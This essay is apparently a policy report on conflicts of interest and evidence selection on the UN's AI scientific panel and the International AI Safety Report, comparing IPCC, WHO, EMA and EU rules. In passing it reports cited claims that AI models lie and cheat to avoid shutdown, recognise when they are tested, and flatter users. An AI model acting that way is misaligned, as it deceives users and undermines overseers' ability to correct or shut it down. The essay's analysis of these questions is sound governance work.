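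A better argument is that a ban would be too blunt. In countries with few research jobs, a good scientist may well have to start a company or work in a foreign company's laboratory. A strict rule would have removed Dramé and Tadesse, two of the Panel's African members, though neither obviously represents the companies that worry governments.

The main argument against having company employees on the Panel is that it has to judge their employers. Its preliminary report warns about the concentration of AI in a small number of firms, and three of its authors work at Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. The September brief was about an incident at OpenAI, in which Microsoft has a large stake. Tadesse runs a laboratory for good causes in Kenya and may have had nothing to gain from how the Panel described the incident, but a government that already distrusts American companies may not believe that.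 Oweke doubts that the Panel can be independent of big tech, partly because some of these firms face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. Nobody has made such an accusation about the Panel.

The preliminary report names GigaChat, Sberbank's model, among examples of open-weight development around the world. It lists AI Journey, a conference Sberbank organises, beside the AI summits as a venue for dialogue, and it cites a trade-magazine article about the accuracy of a health assistant from Sberbank's group. Neznamov may have suggested some or all of this material. But the report also cites Anthropic and OpenAI, which have no employees on the Panel, and a list of models from many regions would probably have included a Russian one anyway. Without records of who proposed what, readers cannot tell whether he suggested any of it.

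Companies can also make their case at the UN without seats on a scientific panel. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, cited an Axios report that the UN and the International Telecommunication Union were setting up an AI for Good Global Commission, due to meet in Geneva on 8 July 2026. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, co-chairs it with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, and its members include the head of Nvidia, the president of Microsoft and a co-founder of Anthropic. Salesforce also has its chief scientist on the Panel.

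The arguments against seating employees of the largest AI developers are stronger, given how little inside knowledge the present members can share, but they are much weaker for someone like Dramé. While governments were still negotiating, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested a compromise that would have allowed up to three experts with industry ties in each working group and added an advisory council for civil society. Nickel could then have explained to a working group how Meta tests its models without being responsible for the whole report. The UN Panel could still use working groups this way for future reports.

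## Declaring and managing conflicts of interest

The UN appointed seven company employees to its Panel in February 2026 and relies on disclosure to keep their interests from shaping the reports. The UN writes in its FAQ that members must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and that this requirement and their service in a personal capacity help keep the Panel's advice impartial. Bodies that have worked with conflicted experts for longer, such as the IPCC and the World Health Organization (WHO), ask for similar information but also have rules for acting on it.

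### From a declaration to a decision

Managing a conflict of interest takes three steps. The expert declares any tie that could bias their judgment, whether or not they think it does. Someone else then judges whether the tie matters for the work in hand. If it does, the body running the assessment asks the expert to stand aside from a decision or chapter (recusal), adds people without the tie to the team, or excludes the expert.

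For example, the Panel's September brief was about the incident at OpenAI. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and one Panel member works for Microsoft. He would declare his salary and any shares. A committee might decide that these interests matter for the brief but not for a chapter on schools. He could then not work on the brief, or members without company ties could check the draft. Excluding him from the Panel would be the safest option for this brief, but the Panel would lose his knowledge of other subjects.

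A body that does nothing more once conflicts of interest are declared leaves readers to judge their effect, which they seem to do badly. The best-known experiments on this are in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore. Students guessed the value of jars of coins that they saw briefly from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Other students, who could look more closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others had a conflict of interest, because they earned more when the guess was too high. Half of the people advised by this second group knew about the conflict.

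Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16.50 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested about $20 when their conflict was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough. Their guesses averaged about $18, compared with about $17 for guessers who didn't know. They also earned less, and their advisers earned more. Cain and his colleagues suggest that disclosure made advisers feel freer to exaggerate, because the guessers had been warned, and that some exaggerated to offset the discount they expected.

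Ministers who read an AI assessment are worse placed than the guessers, who knew that their advisers wanted a high number. A minister who learns that an author works for Meta can't tell which way to correct for bias. The author might play down the dangers of Meta's open-weight models, support strict rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow, or do neither.

The experiment is a weaker guide to what happens inside a panel, because its advisers were students with a few dollars at stake and nobody to contradict them. A UN Panel member has 39 colleagues who can argue back. Those colleagues could also make better use of a declaration than a minister could, because they know the subject. Disclosure can also work before anyone gives advice. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, more of them avoided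 it if they had to disclose it. An academic who knows that the public will see their consulting fees may turn some of them down. That effect depends on other people seeing the declaration.

### What the AI assessments publish

In its 2024 list of principles for the International AI Safety Report, the UK government promised that reports would be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". The procedures that follow don't include a disclosure form, a reviewer or a rule on recusal. Bengio appoints the writers and senior advisers, so in practice he decides whether their ties matter. He may well ask candidates about these in private, but the rules don't assign anyone to ask about his own.

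The editions themselves mostly list contributors' employers, though not everyone's, and include a few notes about contributors who have since changed jobs. No edition appears to include statements about shares, grants or consulting fees.

Excluding company staff, as Mila did when it recruited for the first report, addresses conflicts of interest without asking anyone to declare them. The rule is easy to apply and check, but it misses ties that a job title doesn't reveal.

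The UN asks members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for more information, but publishes less about how it handles their disclosures. Its FAQ doesn't explain who receives them, whether a committee reviews them, or what happens to a member with a serious conflict. When the preliminary report came out in July, the menu on the panel's website had pages for the members, a timeline and resources, but none for members' interests. Tucker and colleagues also noted that the report had no declarations by individual members. The members' biographies do name their employers, as the International AI Safety Report does for its writers.

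The gap goes back to the vague founding resolution that Oweke describes in his Council on Foreign Relations article. The resolution left the rules on conflicts of interest to the co-chairs and vice-chairs, who have interests of their own. As a result, there was no committee to handle Ukraine's complaint about Neznamov in February.

The UN does publish the outside funding of its independent human rights experts. UN Watch (2026), a campaign group, compared their annual disclosures with tax filings and grant records, and claims that the experts left out $11.8 million in cash and other support. UN Watch is hostile to many of these experts, so its figures need independent checking. But it could make the comparison only because the disclosures were public. Without public disclosures from the AI Panel, nobody outside the UN could notice if a member forgot to report a grant.

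### Who pays for the UN Panel

The Panel needs donors because the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources". When Guterres presented the members at a press conference, a journalist said the UN was running out of money and asked how it would pay for the Panel. According to the UN transcript, Guterres said he had no doubt that funding could be found, since the Panel served a global interest. Five months later, the preliminary report thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

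Tucker and colleagues want to know how much each funder gave, whether it was money or help in kind, and on what conditions. They stress that the missing details are not evidence of capture. But they find it awkward for a Panel that warns about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and companies to depend on three rich governments and a fund that grew out of a technology fortune.

None of the donors has a formal say over the text. Their influence would more likely come from the Panel's need for money next year, and its strength depends on each donor's share of the budget, for which figures are missing. Losing a donor who pays most of the budget would do far more damage than losing one who pays a tenth. Conditions also matter, since money given for a brief on a particular subject, rather than for the Panel as a whole, limits the members' freedom to choose their subjects.

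One of the donors, the Omidyar Network, also has an old tie to a co-chair, Maria Ressa. In 2015 it invested in Rappler, the news site she co-founded, and it gave up its holding in 2018 after the Philippine authorities used the investment as grounds to try to close the site. These events were widely reported at the time, and nothing suggests that the tie affected the donation or the report. A published declaration would cover it in two lines, so that no journalist could later present it as a discovery.

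Tucker and colleagues make five proposals. In three, they ask the Panel to be open about how it reaches its conclusions and where its members disagree. The other two are for the member states and the UN Secretariat. One is to publish full declarations for all Panel members and the amounts and conditions of all donations, and to set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with recusal rules and attention to balance in author teams. The other is to pool the donations, so that nobody can match a government's money to a particular report, and to separate the Panel's scientific work from its secretariat.

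Publishing the amounts would cost almost nothing, and there seems to be no good reason not to. Pooling contributions is riskier. Some donors give to get credit for a specific project, and a Panel without a secure budget might end up with less money. The IPCC relies on voluntary contributions to a common trust fund, so pooling can work, but the IPCC has had decades to build its list of contributors.

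The critics have interests too, and they disclosed them. Besides Dignum's former seat on the UN advisory body, they list grants to their laboratory at Umeå University from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. The editors of *Tech Policy Press*, which published the article, added that they had received money from the Omidyar Network, one of the Panel's donors. A strict reader could connect the EU grants with the critics' complaint that the Panel had neglected existing laws such as the EU AI Act. The critics also seem to have had a rival design for the Panel. In a submission to the UN, the AI Policy Lab (2025), apparently the same laboratory, proposed that a scientific advisory board oversee the Panel and review its work. None of this makes their criticism wrong. Readers can weigh these disclosures because they are printed under the article, but they can't do the same for the Panel's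 40 members.

Three of the five authors returned to the subject after the Panel's September brief. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) list the Panel's "structural opacity" among their four main concerns, so they don't think the UN has dealt with the problem.

### The allegation about OpenAI's and Anthropic's funders

The British news outlet Byline Times published a more serious claim on 25 September, four days after the brief on the OpenAI incident. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reports that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. His headline names OpenAI and Anthropic.

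The headline quotes one word of the UN's response, "conflicts", which could mean very different things. The UN might have admitted that a member's interests had compromised the Panel's work, which would be a scandal. It might instead have said that members had declared potential conflicts, as its rules require, or that people in a small field often share funders. Either of those statements would be routine. The headline alone doesn't show which the UN meant, so the claim that it conceded anything damaging is still an allegation.

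The ties are also indirect. A Panel member whose research is funded by a donor who financed Anthropic doesn't thereby own a share in the company, but the donor might prefer a report that favours it, and the member might hope for another grant. How much this matters depends on whether the donor still owns shares, how much of the member's income or budget comes from the donor, and whether the member worked on the passages about the company. Readers can't learn this from a list of names and links, but they could learn most of it from declarations that include amounts and dates.

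Bengio has a publicly documented tie of this type, which may or may not be one that Ahmed has in mind. When Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025, press reports put its initial funding at about $30 million and named the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt's philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and Open Philanthropy among the donors. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, took part in it. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit. These donors have funded AI safety for years, and many of them presumably backed Anthropic because it promised to be more careful than its competitors. That makes it less likely that they want the Panel to protect the company, but they still have financial interests in a company that the Panel writes about.

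### Bengio and LawZero

Bengio's role at LawZero raises a bigger question about conflicts of interest than the organisation's donors do. The United Nations lists him as LawZero's co-president in his member entry. The organisation is trying to build AI that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals of its own, partly so that this AI can act as a check on AI agents. Bengio founded it because he thinks agents could escape human control.

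Some would count Bengio's position as a conflict of interest. The Panel chose loss of control over AI agents as the subject of its first brief, and if governments take that danger seriously, LawZero's work becomes more important and probably easier to fund. This can matter even if Bengio isn't greedy, because he has staff to pay and a research programme that depends on one view of the risk. It would be awkward for him to co-chair a report that concluded the risk was small.

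Others would call Bengio's role at LawZero expertise rather than a conflict of interest. He began warning about AI risks before he founded LawZero, so his views led to the job. As a professor with a Turing Award, he could work on almost anything he liked. Few people object when the heads of climate institutes write climate reports. A rule that disqualified scientists for acting on their conclusions would favour people who studied a danger and did nothing about it.

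The IPCC distinguishes conflicts of interest from bias, by which it means a strongly held view. It manages bias by choosing author teams with different perspectives, and doesn't require anyone to give up their opinions. Bengio's views on AI risk would fall under bias, while his post at LawZero would be an interest to declare, since the IPCC includes professional interests as well as financial ones. He would also have to declare the post to WHO, because its form requires experts to state whether they have held a post, paid or unpaid, in which they defended a position on the subject.

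Bengio would not have to resign if he declared LawZero as an interest. A committee could reasonably let him co-chair the Panel but ask Ressa to lead on briefs about AI agents, with Bengio commenting like any other member. The Panel would lose some of his knowledge during drafting, but its warnings about agents would be harder to dismiss as his personal cause. People already associate the subject with him, because he has written a blog post on why AI agents lie and cheat and attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days after the brief came out. The same reasoning applies to the International AI Safety Report, except that it has no co-chair to take over.

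### How other bodies do it

The IPCC went more than 20 years without a policy on conflicts of interest. In 2010, after an embarrassing error about Himalayan glaciers was discovered, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. Newspapers were also accusing the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, of profiting from advice to banks and energy companies. The fees had gone to the research institute he ran in Delhi, and the accountants KPMG found no evidence that he had gained personally. But the IPCC had no declaration or committee decision to cite. The reviewers recommended a strict policy, and the IPCC adopted one in 2011.

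The academies have faced this problem with their own reports. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a report "however competent a panel may be".

IPCC authors and leaders declare their interests on confidential forms. Senior scientists in each working group check the authors' forms, and a standing committee handles the leaders' forms and difficult cases. An expert with a conflict normally has to end it or give up the role. The IPCC may make an exception for someone whose contribution is unique, but it then has to publish the conflict, the reason for the exception and how it is managing the conflict. Outsiders can therefore see the exceptions, which are the decisions most likely to be disputed, but they can't check the ordinary ones.

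The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, publishes its experts' declarations online in searchable form. Its staff give each expert an interest level that determines what they may do, and current employees of drug companies can't take part in its assessments. This is the most open of the systems, and Tucker and colleagues recommend something close to it. However, it would be harder to apply to AI. A drug assessment concerns an identifiable product, so staff can check an expert's interests against a short list of companies. It would be harder to decide which shareholdings create a conflict of interest for a chapter on AI and jobs, because the chapter affects nearly every company.

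WHO collects experts' declarations of interest before each meeting, and its staff decide whether each expert can take part fully, only in some discussions or not at all. It publishes the names of proposed experts in advance so that the public can object, and summarises the relevant interests in the report. Its cancer agency also lets scientists with important knowledge and a serious conflict attend as "invited specialists", who answer questions but don't write about the cancer evidence or vote on the conclusion. The UN Panel could invite company researchers on the same terms.

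The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office and alert it to dangerous models. The European Union (2025) requires the panel's experts to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and the Act makes their declarations of interest public. Article 8 of the European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) requires the panel to adopt procedures, in agreement with its secretariat, for putting its principles into practice, and to review those procedures at least every two years.

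| Body | What experts declare | Who sees it | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International AI Safety Report | Employer; the 2024 rules promise openness about interests in general | Readers see most employers | No published procedure; the chair chooses the contributors |
| UN Panel | Financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict | Not stated; no published declarations in July 2026 | No published procedure |
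| California report | Institution | Readers | No published procedure |
| IPCC | Financial, professional and other relevant interests | Working-group leaders and a standing committee | The expert ends the conflict or gives up the role; the IPCC publishes any exception |
| EMA | Ties to the drug industry | Anyone | Restrictions that depend on the expert's interest level |
| WHO | Jobs, grants, shares and public positions, among others | WHO staff; the public sees a summary | Full participation, partial exclusion or total exclusion |
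| EU AI Act panel | Interests in general, with independence from AI providers as a condition | Anyone | Experts with ties to a provider should not serve |

The EU's rule would remove at least six of the UN Panel's seven company employees, since their employers all provide AI systems. It might eventually affect Bengio too, because the Act counts an organisation as a provider even if it gives its AI away, so the president of a non-profit that released a model in Europe would probably be ineligible. A strict rule makes sense for a panel whose alerts can lead officials to investigate a company. The UN Panel has no such power, and it needs members from countries where the best AI jobs are in foreign companies' labs.

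WHO's approach would suit the UN Panel better because it allows different decisions for different people and subjects. It needs staff who can say no to eminent scientists, and at the UN they would probably come from the secretariat, which Tucker and colleagues want to keep at a distance from the science. A small committee of outsiders would avoid that problem. The IPCC took about a year after the 2010 review to adopt its policy, and the Panel's next annual report is due in May 2027. The Panel can build on an existing requirement that its members disclose their interests to the UN.

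## How the choice of people affects the evidence used

Conflict-of-interest rules can keep a person off a chapter, but the other contributors still choose what goes in it. Researchers publish far more on AI than any assessment can cite, so the contributors have to set a scope, find sources, judge which ones are good enough and word the conclusions. Different people lead each step.

| Step | International AI Safety Report (2026 edition) | UN Panel |
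| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the scope | Bengio, with two advisers during the planning phase | The General Assembly sets the limits, and the 40 members choose subjects within them |
| Finding sources | The writers of each section | The members, with three drafting staff from the UN University |
| Judging sources | The writers, though Bengio can overrule them | The members, who have published no criteria |
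| Wording the conclusions | The writers, with Bengio having the final say | The members, by "broad consensus" |

The people who search the literature have more influence over the evidence used than those who see the draft later. Reviewers can object to a weak study in the draft, but they will notice that a study is missing only if they already know about it.

### Setting the scope

The 2026 Report concentrates on emerging risks and so leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. In his foreword, Bengio explains this focus by citing consultation, the UN Panel's broader remit and his view that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. Bengio and colleagues also point to the Bletchley Declaration from the 2023 summit, which stressed risks at the frontier of AI but recognised effects on human rights, fairness and privacy.

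These reasons are sensible, but they don't fully explain the choice of risks. The 2026 Report says it focuses on emerging risks because the evidence dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is thinnest. Yet it kept AI-generated media and cyberattacks, for which it considers the evidence robust, and dropped environmental costs, for which the UN Panel finds that standardised measurement is still lacking. Its chapter on capabilities does discuss energy, but as a bottleneck that could slow AI progress.

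Leaving subjects to the UN Panel was also risky. When Bengio's planning phase ended in July 2025, governments were still negotiating the resolution that would create the Panel. Its members first met a month after the Report came out.

The United Nations preliminary report covers several of the dropped subjects. It has substantial passages on bias and privacy, and sections on market concentration and the gap between countries in AI capacity, two more subjects that had sections in the 2025 edition but have none in the 2026 contents list. But it has only one bullet point on environmental impacts in its findings and two passing mentions of copyright, one about the need for legal clarity on training data and one about the open question of how copyright law will adapt. An official who wants an overview of environmental impacts or copyright is probably better off with the 2025 edition.

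The page counts give some support to the view that the new scope favours the subjects on which Bengio and the AI safety institutes work. Malicious use gets 26 pages, malfunctions 13, and systemic risks, meaning those that come from widespread use of AI across society, only 12. But it seems unlikely that Bengio narrowed the scope to promote his own main concern, loss of control, which gets only eight pages. The two systemic risks in this edition, to jobs and to human autonomy, are also of wide public interest, and the section on autonomy is new. A more plausible explanation is that the few people planning the Report included no specialist who would argue for covering the environment or copyright.

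Other people might have chosen a different scope for the Report. In his foreword to the same edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that AI safety in India and the Global South is closely tied to inclusion. He lists "concentration of power" among the subjects the Report reviews, though no section has that title.

### Finding and judging sources

Readers of the 2026 Report can see roughly how much it relies on AI companies, because it marks some references with an asterisk that seems to indicate work from those companies. The references for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have one, for example, but the reference for Apertus, a model from Swiss public institutions, does not. Of the 81 sources that first appear in the section on current capabilities, 27 have an asterisk.

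That is a third of the sources, though none of the 33 people who wrote the text lists an AI company as an employer. They could hardly have avoided company sources, since companies are often the only ones to publish details of their own models.

Some of the Report's evidence also comes from organisations that take part in it. The OECD, which has a seat on the Expert Advisory Panel, developed the four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, from stagnation to acceleration. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, worked with the writers on capability forecasts. Bengio presents both as improvements to the Report, and they probably are, but the OECD also comments on the draft and is unlikely to review its own scenarios as critically as others would.

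The UN Panel's list of 386 references has no marks to show which sources come from companies. It does show the effect of membership more directly than anything in the 2026 Report. At least 17 entries have a Panel member among their authors, and nine of the 40 members account for all of them. For instance:

- Bernhard Schölkopf co-wrote the article behind a full-page box, with a diagram, on why language models produce fluent text more easily than true text.
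- Anna Korhonen co-wrote the paper from which the Panel takes its estimate that more than 1,000 languages have the foundations for inclusion in AI systems.
- Bilal Mateen is the first author of a preprint that the Panel cites for improved outcomes from an AI tool for clinicians in Kenya.

The total is less than 5% of the list, which isn't much for 40 prominent researchers who know their own fields best. Korhonen's estimate may well be the best available, but the Panel might have given the subject less space, or used another figure, if she hadn't been a member.

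Less obvious sources may have been added in the same way. A sentence on monitoring food security in more than 90 countries has two references, one of which is a Russian consultancy's report on AI in Russian agriculture. Bengio's writing group, nearly all of whom work in Europe and North America, seems very unlikely to have found that report on its own.

The UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report share a chair, and the Panel also uses the report as a source. The Panel's reference list includes the 2026 edition twice and one of the 2025 updates once. The Panel cites them eight times in total, including for its account of the evidence dilemma and for the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill".

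### Wording the conclusions

A claim can change a good deal between the body of a report and its summary. In its section on AI agents, the UN Panel writes that self-driving laboratories, in which AI helps to choose and run experiments, have produced more than ten times as much data in materials discovery. In the executive summary, this becomes a tenfold increase in the speed of discovery, a much bigger claim. The economics section states that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The summary changes the year to 1945 and "roughly" to "over", and does not mention the United States.

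Both changes make AI or technology look better, so they don't fit the complaint that the Panel is too gloomy. They look like the result of haste. Outsiders can't tell who made them, because three drafting staff and nine rapporteurs worked alongside the 40 members.

On the 2026 Report's page of key developments, for example, Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. This seems to be based on the best systems succeeding 80% of the time at tasks that take a person 25 minutes. Many employers wouldn't call a programmer with that success rate reliable.

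The writers also list what AI can and can't do under the words "Most experts agree", without citing a survey. The things it can't do include solving maths and science problems that require novel insight. "Most experts" can only mean the writers' impression of their field, so people with different colleagues might have drawn up a different list.

### The same subjects in both reports

Apart from Bengio, the two reports have mostly different contributors. Three subjects show how far the texts diverge. The first is the length of tasks that AI can complete, and much of the evidence on it comes from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models but doesn't build them.

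| Subject | Space in the 2026 Report | Space in the UN preliminary report | Who produced the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of tasks AI completes | Short passages in several places and a projection to 2030 | A passage in the summary, half of a chart and a few sentences | METR for both; the UN Panel also uses Epoch AI |
| Loss of control | An eight-page section | No section; short passages in five places | Mostly AI safety researchers, in the UN report |
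| Environmental costs | A footnote that mentions the omission | One bullet point, one entry among the evidence gaps and a planned brief | UN agencies, universities, non-profits, the International Energy Agency and Google, in the UN report |

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half of the time. Bengio and colleagues report that this length doubles about every seven months for software tasks. They say the best systems succeed half of the time on tasks of just over two hours, and conclude that reliable automation of long or complex tasks "remains infeasible". If the trend holds, they expect that by 2030 systems will handle well-defined software tasks that take a human expert several days.

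The United Nations report gives a doubling time of "four to seven months" but no success rate. The Panel writes that, at this pace, agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. A reader could easily conclude that agents will complete them reliably.

Some of the difference comes from newer data. The 2026 Report covers evidence published before December 2025, while the Panel could use a chart from Epoch AI in which the doubling time fell from 6.6 months to 4.6 months after October 2024. But the Panel also cites METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which warns that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The Panel leaves out this warning, although days and weeks are well beyond that limit.

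METR also ran a trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower when they used the AI tools of early 2025. Bengio's writers and the Panel both relied on METR's work, but only Bengio's writers cite this less flattering result.

The UN report's discussion of loss of control is shorter and more alarming. Bengio and colleagues define the term and say in their summary that current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks but are improving in relevant areas. The Panel doesn't define the term or say that current systems lack these capabilities. It writes that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain more agency and that current oversight can't manage it adequately, without citing a source for either claim.

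Where the Panel does cite sources on the subject, they come from a small community. It supports the claim that models lie and cheat to avoid shutdown with a 2024 survey co-written by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. Its source on models that recognise tests is a paper co-written by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. Both men were informal reviewers of the 2026 Report. For the claim that methods of keeping control remain underdeveloped, the Panel cites a 2015 paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. A paper that old can't show much about the methods of 2026. None of these sources comes from someone known for doubting the danger.

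The Panel handles disagreement much better in economics. It gives forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply, and cites a source for each. The same 40 people approved both passages, so the difference can't come from the membership as a whole. It might come from the specialists who drafted each passage, but their names aren't public.

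The Panel is confident that environmental impacts are "growing significantly" and lists energy, water, emissions, minerals and electronic waste, but it gives no figures. Its sources include a study by Google staff of the company's own services. One of the Panel's seven domains has the environment in its title, but only one of the six bullet points there covers it, and a long box on cyberattacks follows. The Panel names the environment first among the subjects of its planned briefs, but its first published brief was on loss of control.

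### What the critics of the UN report get right

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the Panel warns about developers testing their own systems but then relies on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, including benchmark scores and the doubling time of tasks.

The Panel opens its findings with a chart of three benchmarks. OpenAI paid for one of them, FrontierMath, and another, Humanity's Last Exam, comes partly from Scale AI, which sells training data to developers. The doubling time is a weaker example of evidence tied to developers, because METR isn't a developer, though it needs the companies' cooperation to test unreleased models.

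Developers' own documents make up only about 30 of the 386 references, and a dozen of those just identify open models. But the Panel uses some of the rest without much care. It writes that "AI developers" reportedly generate 75% of their new code with AI, and its only source is a blog post by Google's chief executive. The box on cyberattacks relies heavily on what Anthropic published about its own Mythos model. Tucker and colleagues are right that the Panel doesn't explain how it allows for developers' interests when it uses such evidence. The Panel could at least copy the practice of marking these sources with asterisks.

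They also argue that the Panel emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gives less attention to the harms and inequalities of existing systems. This is wrong if measured by length. The sections on testing frontier models and on AI agents take up about three of the 13 pages in the second part of the report. Most of the rest is about market concentration, neglected languages, unequal capacity, misinformation and human rights.

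The complaint is more justified when it concerns emphasis. On its web page, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives one "central warning", that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities. Few ministers will read all 13 pages, so the choice of headline matters more than the page count. The Panel hasn't explained how it chose this warning.

A third objection is that the Panel dwells on the weaknesses of AI governance instead of building on existing rules, such as the EU's AI Act and China's regulations on algorithms. The Panel does mention the EU's incident reporting duties and an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities, and it writes that "most instruments needed already exist". But it doesn't discuss China's binding rules, which is strange for a global body with two Chinese members.

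Salvaggio concentrates on the definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped the phrase in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 doesn't mention human-defined objectives either, but it describes a system "designed to operate" with some autonomy. In the Panel's definition, AI systems "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of designers or objectives. Salvaggio worries that governments without their own experts will copy this wording and find it harder to hold companies responsible.

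He is right about the definition and about some sentences elsewhere. For example, the Panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering their users, "to prolong interactions", although companies trained the chatbots and chose to release them. But he exaggerates in claiming that the responsible people are effectively absent from the report. The Panel writes in its section on concentration that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and releases, and in its section on misinformation that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable". The definition is inconsistent with these passages, perhaps because different people drafted them and nobody had time to reconcile their work.

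Bengio has the final say over the 2026 Report, so it is a useful check on whether the wording comes from him. If his outlook removed people from definitions, they should be missing there too. But the report introduces general-purpose AI by describing how developers build it in stages, using data, computing power and specialist labour.

Salvaggio also claims, mistakenly, that the Panel relies on benchmarks without acknowledging their limits. Right after the chart of scores, the Panel explains that models may have memorised the answers, that many tests have become too easy, and that models may notice when someone is testing them. Salvaggio could fairly have said that the Panel doesn't apply these warnings to the scores it has just presented.

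The harshest criticism comes from the Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, in its *Statement on the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel*. The foundation calls the report a "citation collage" and considers the Panel redundant because UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union already work on AI. Its main argument is that the Panel documents the concentration of wealth in AI but avoids discussing ownership and profit.

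The Panel says a little about ownership. It names companies that dominate parts of the supply chain, including Nvidia in chip design, and notes that such firms can charge high prices. It also asks "who owns the stack", meaning the chips, computing power and models, but only in a list of questions for further study. The Manushya Foundation has a stronger point about profit. The Panel links chatbots that maximise engagement to deaths and recommends legal incentives for safer systems, but it doesn't explain that companies earn money from engagement.

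The foundation wants the Panel to make ownership and the companies' business model its central finding. Evidence that a few firms control AI doesn't show that different owners would make it safer, so the Panel would need other research to support that conclusion. The foundation also objects that the Panel compares countries, because it considers the divide between the owners of AI and everyone else more important. The focus on countries has more to do with who commissioned the Panel than with who its members are, since a panel that writes for 193 governments will naturally tell each of them how it compares with the others.

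### Why the comparison can't isolate the effect of the people

The two reports differ in much more than their contributors. Bengio's team was asked to assess the risks of general-purpose AI, had about a year from planning to publication, and produced some 220 pages. The UN Panel had a much broader remit and about three months, and produced 58 pages. Government nominees and outside reviewers commented on the 2026 Report, while the Panel has not yet consulted widely. The Panel also wrote later, so it could draw on newer data and the 2026 Report.

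Each of these differences could produce what looks like an effect of membership. A shorter text leaves less room for success rates and qualifications. Newer data gave a shorter doubling time. The 2026 Report omits the environment because of a decision about scope, and the UN report may give it so little space because the members ran out of time.

Loss of control is the most puzzling case. If Bengio pushed assessments towards alarm, the stronger wording should be in the report where he has the final say, but it is in the other one. The sceptics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor both worked on the 2026 Report, so one of them may have asked for the sentence about current systems, in which case the choice of people affected the wording. But new evidence between December and June may also have made the Panel less willing to offer reassurance, or someone may have cut a similar sentence to save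 space. The published texts are compatible with all three explanations.

Comparing the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report removes some of these problems, because the chair, the commissioner and nearly all the senior advisers stayed the same. Bengio replaced most of the writers, but he also changed the scope, and a year of new research came out in between, so the comparison still can't show which differences came from the new writers.

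### What a better test would need

A convincing test would give two or more panels the same question, deadline, page limit and rules, and stop them from talking to each other. The question should be narrow, and its answer should be known within a few years. For example, the panels could be asked what length of task AI agents will complete half of the time in two years. The organisers could then learn whether the panels disagreed and which was closer to the truth.

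The test needs more than two panels, because any two groups of experts will differ somewhat by chance. With four, the organisers could recruit two panels with one mix of people, such as academics only, and two with another, such as academics, company researchers and civil-society experts. If panels with the same mix differ as much as panels with different mixes, the test provides no evidence that the mix matters. Four panels could only reveal a large effect, so this result wouldn't rule out a small one.

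The test could also separate finding sources from judging them. In the first round, each panel would get only the question and search for its own evidence. In the second, the organisers would give every panel all the evidence found in the first. Members would rate each study privately before any discussion, so the organisers could see how much the group or its chair later changed their minds. Some members could get the studies without the authors' names, to check whether members trust a result less when they know it comes from a company.

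Finding people for an experiment shouldn't be difficult, since more than 2,600 applied for the UN Panel. Paying them and keeping them apart would be harder, and volunteers might work less carefully than experts whose report is going to ministers. The results also wouldn't cover the influence of reviewers, secretariats and summit deadlines.

A much cheaper version would use the people already appointed. Bengio could ask the UN Panel's members and the 2026 Report's writers to rate the same 20 studies on loss of control, separately and in private, and publish both sets of ratings. He has a role in both groups, so someone else should choose the studies.

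## What studies of expert panels in other fields found

Nobody has tested whether membership matters on AI panels. The best measurements come from medicine, where US regulators publish transcripts that show how outside advisers voted and which of them had money at stake. For pesticides, pollinators and sea levels, researchers have mostly studied individual disputes. Those studies give weaker evidence, but they involve experts assessing a body of research, which is closer to what AI panels do than voting on a product.

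### Votes on new drugs

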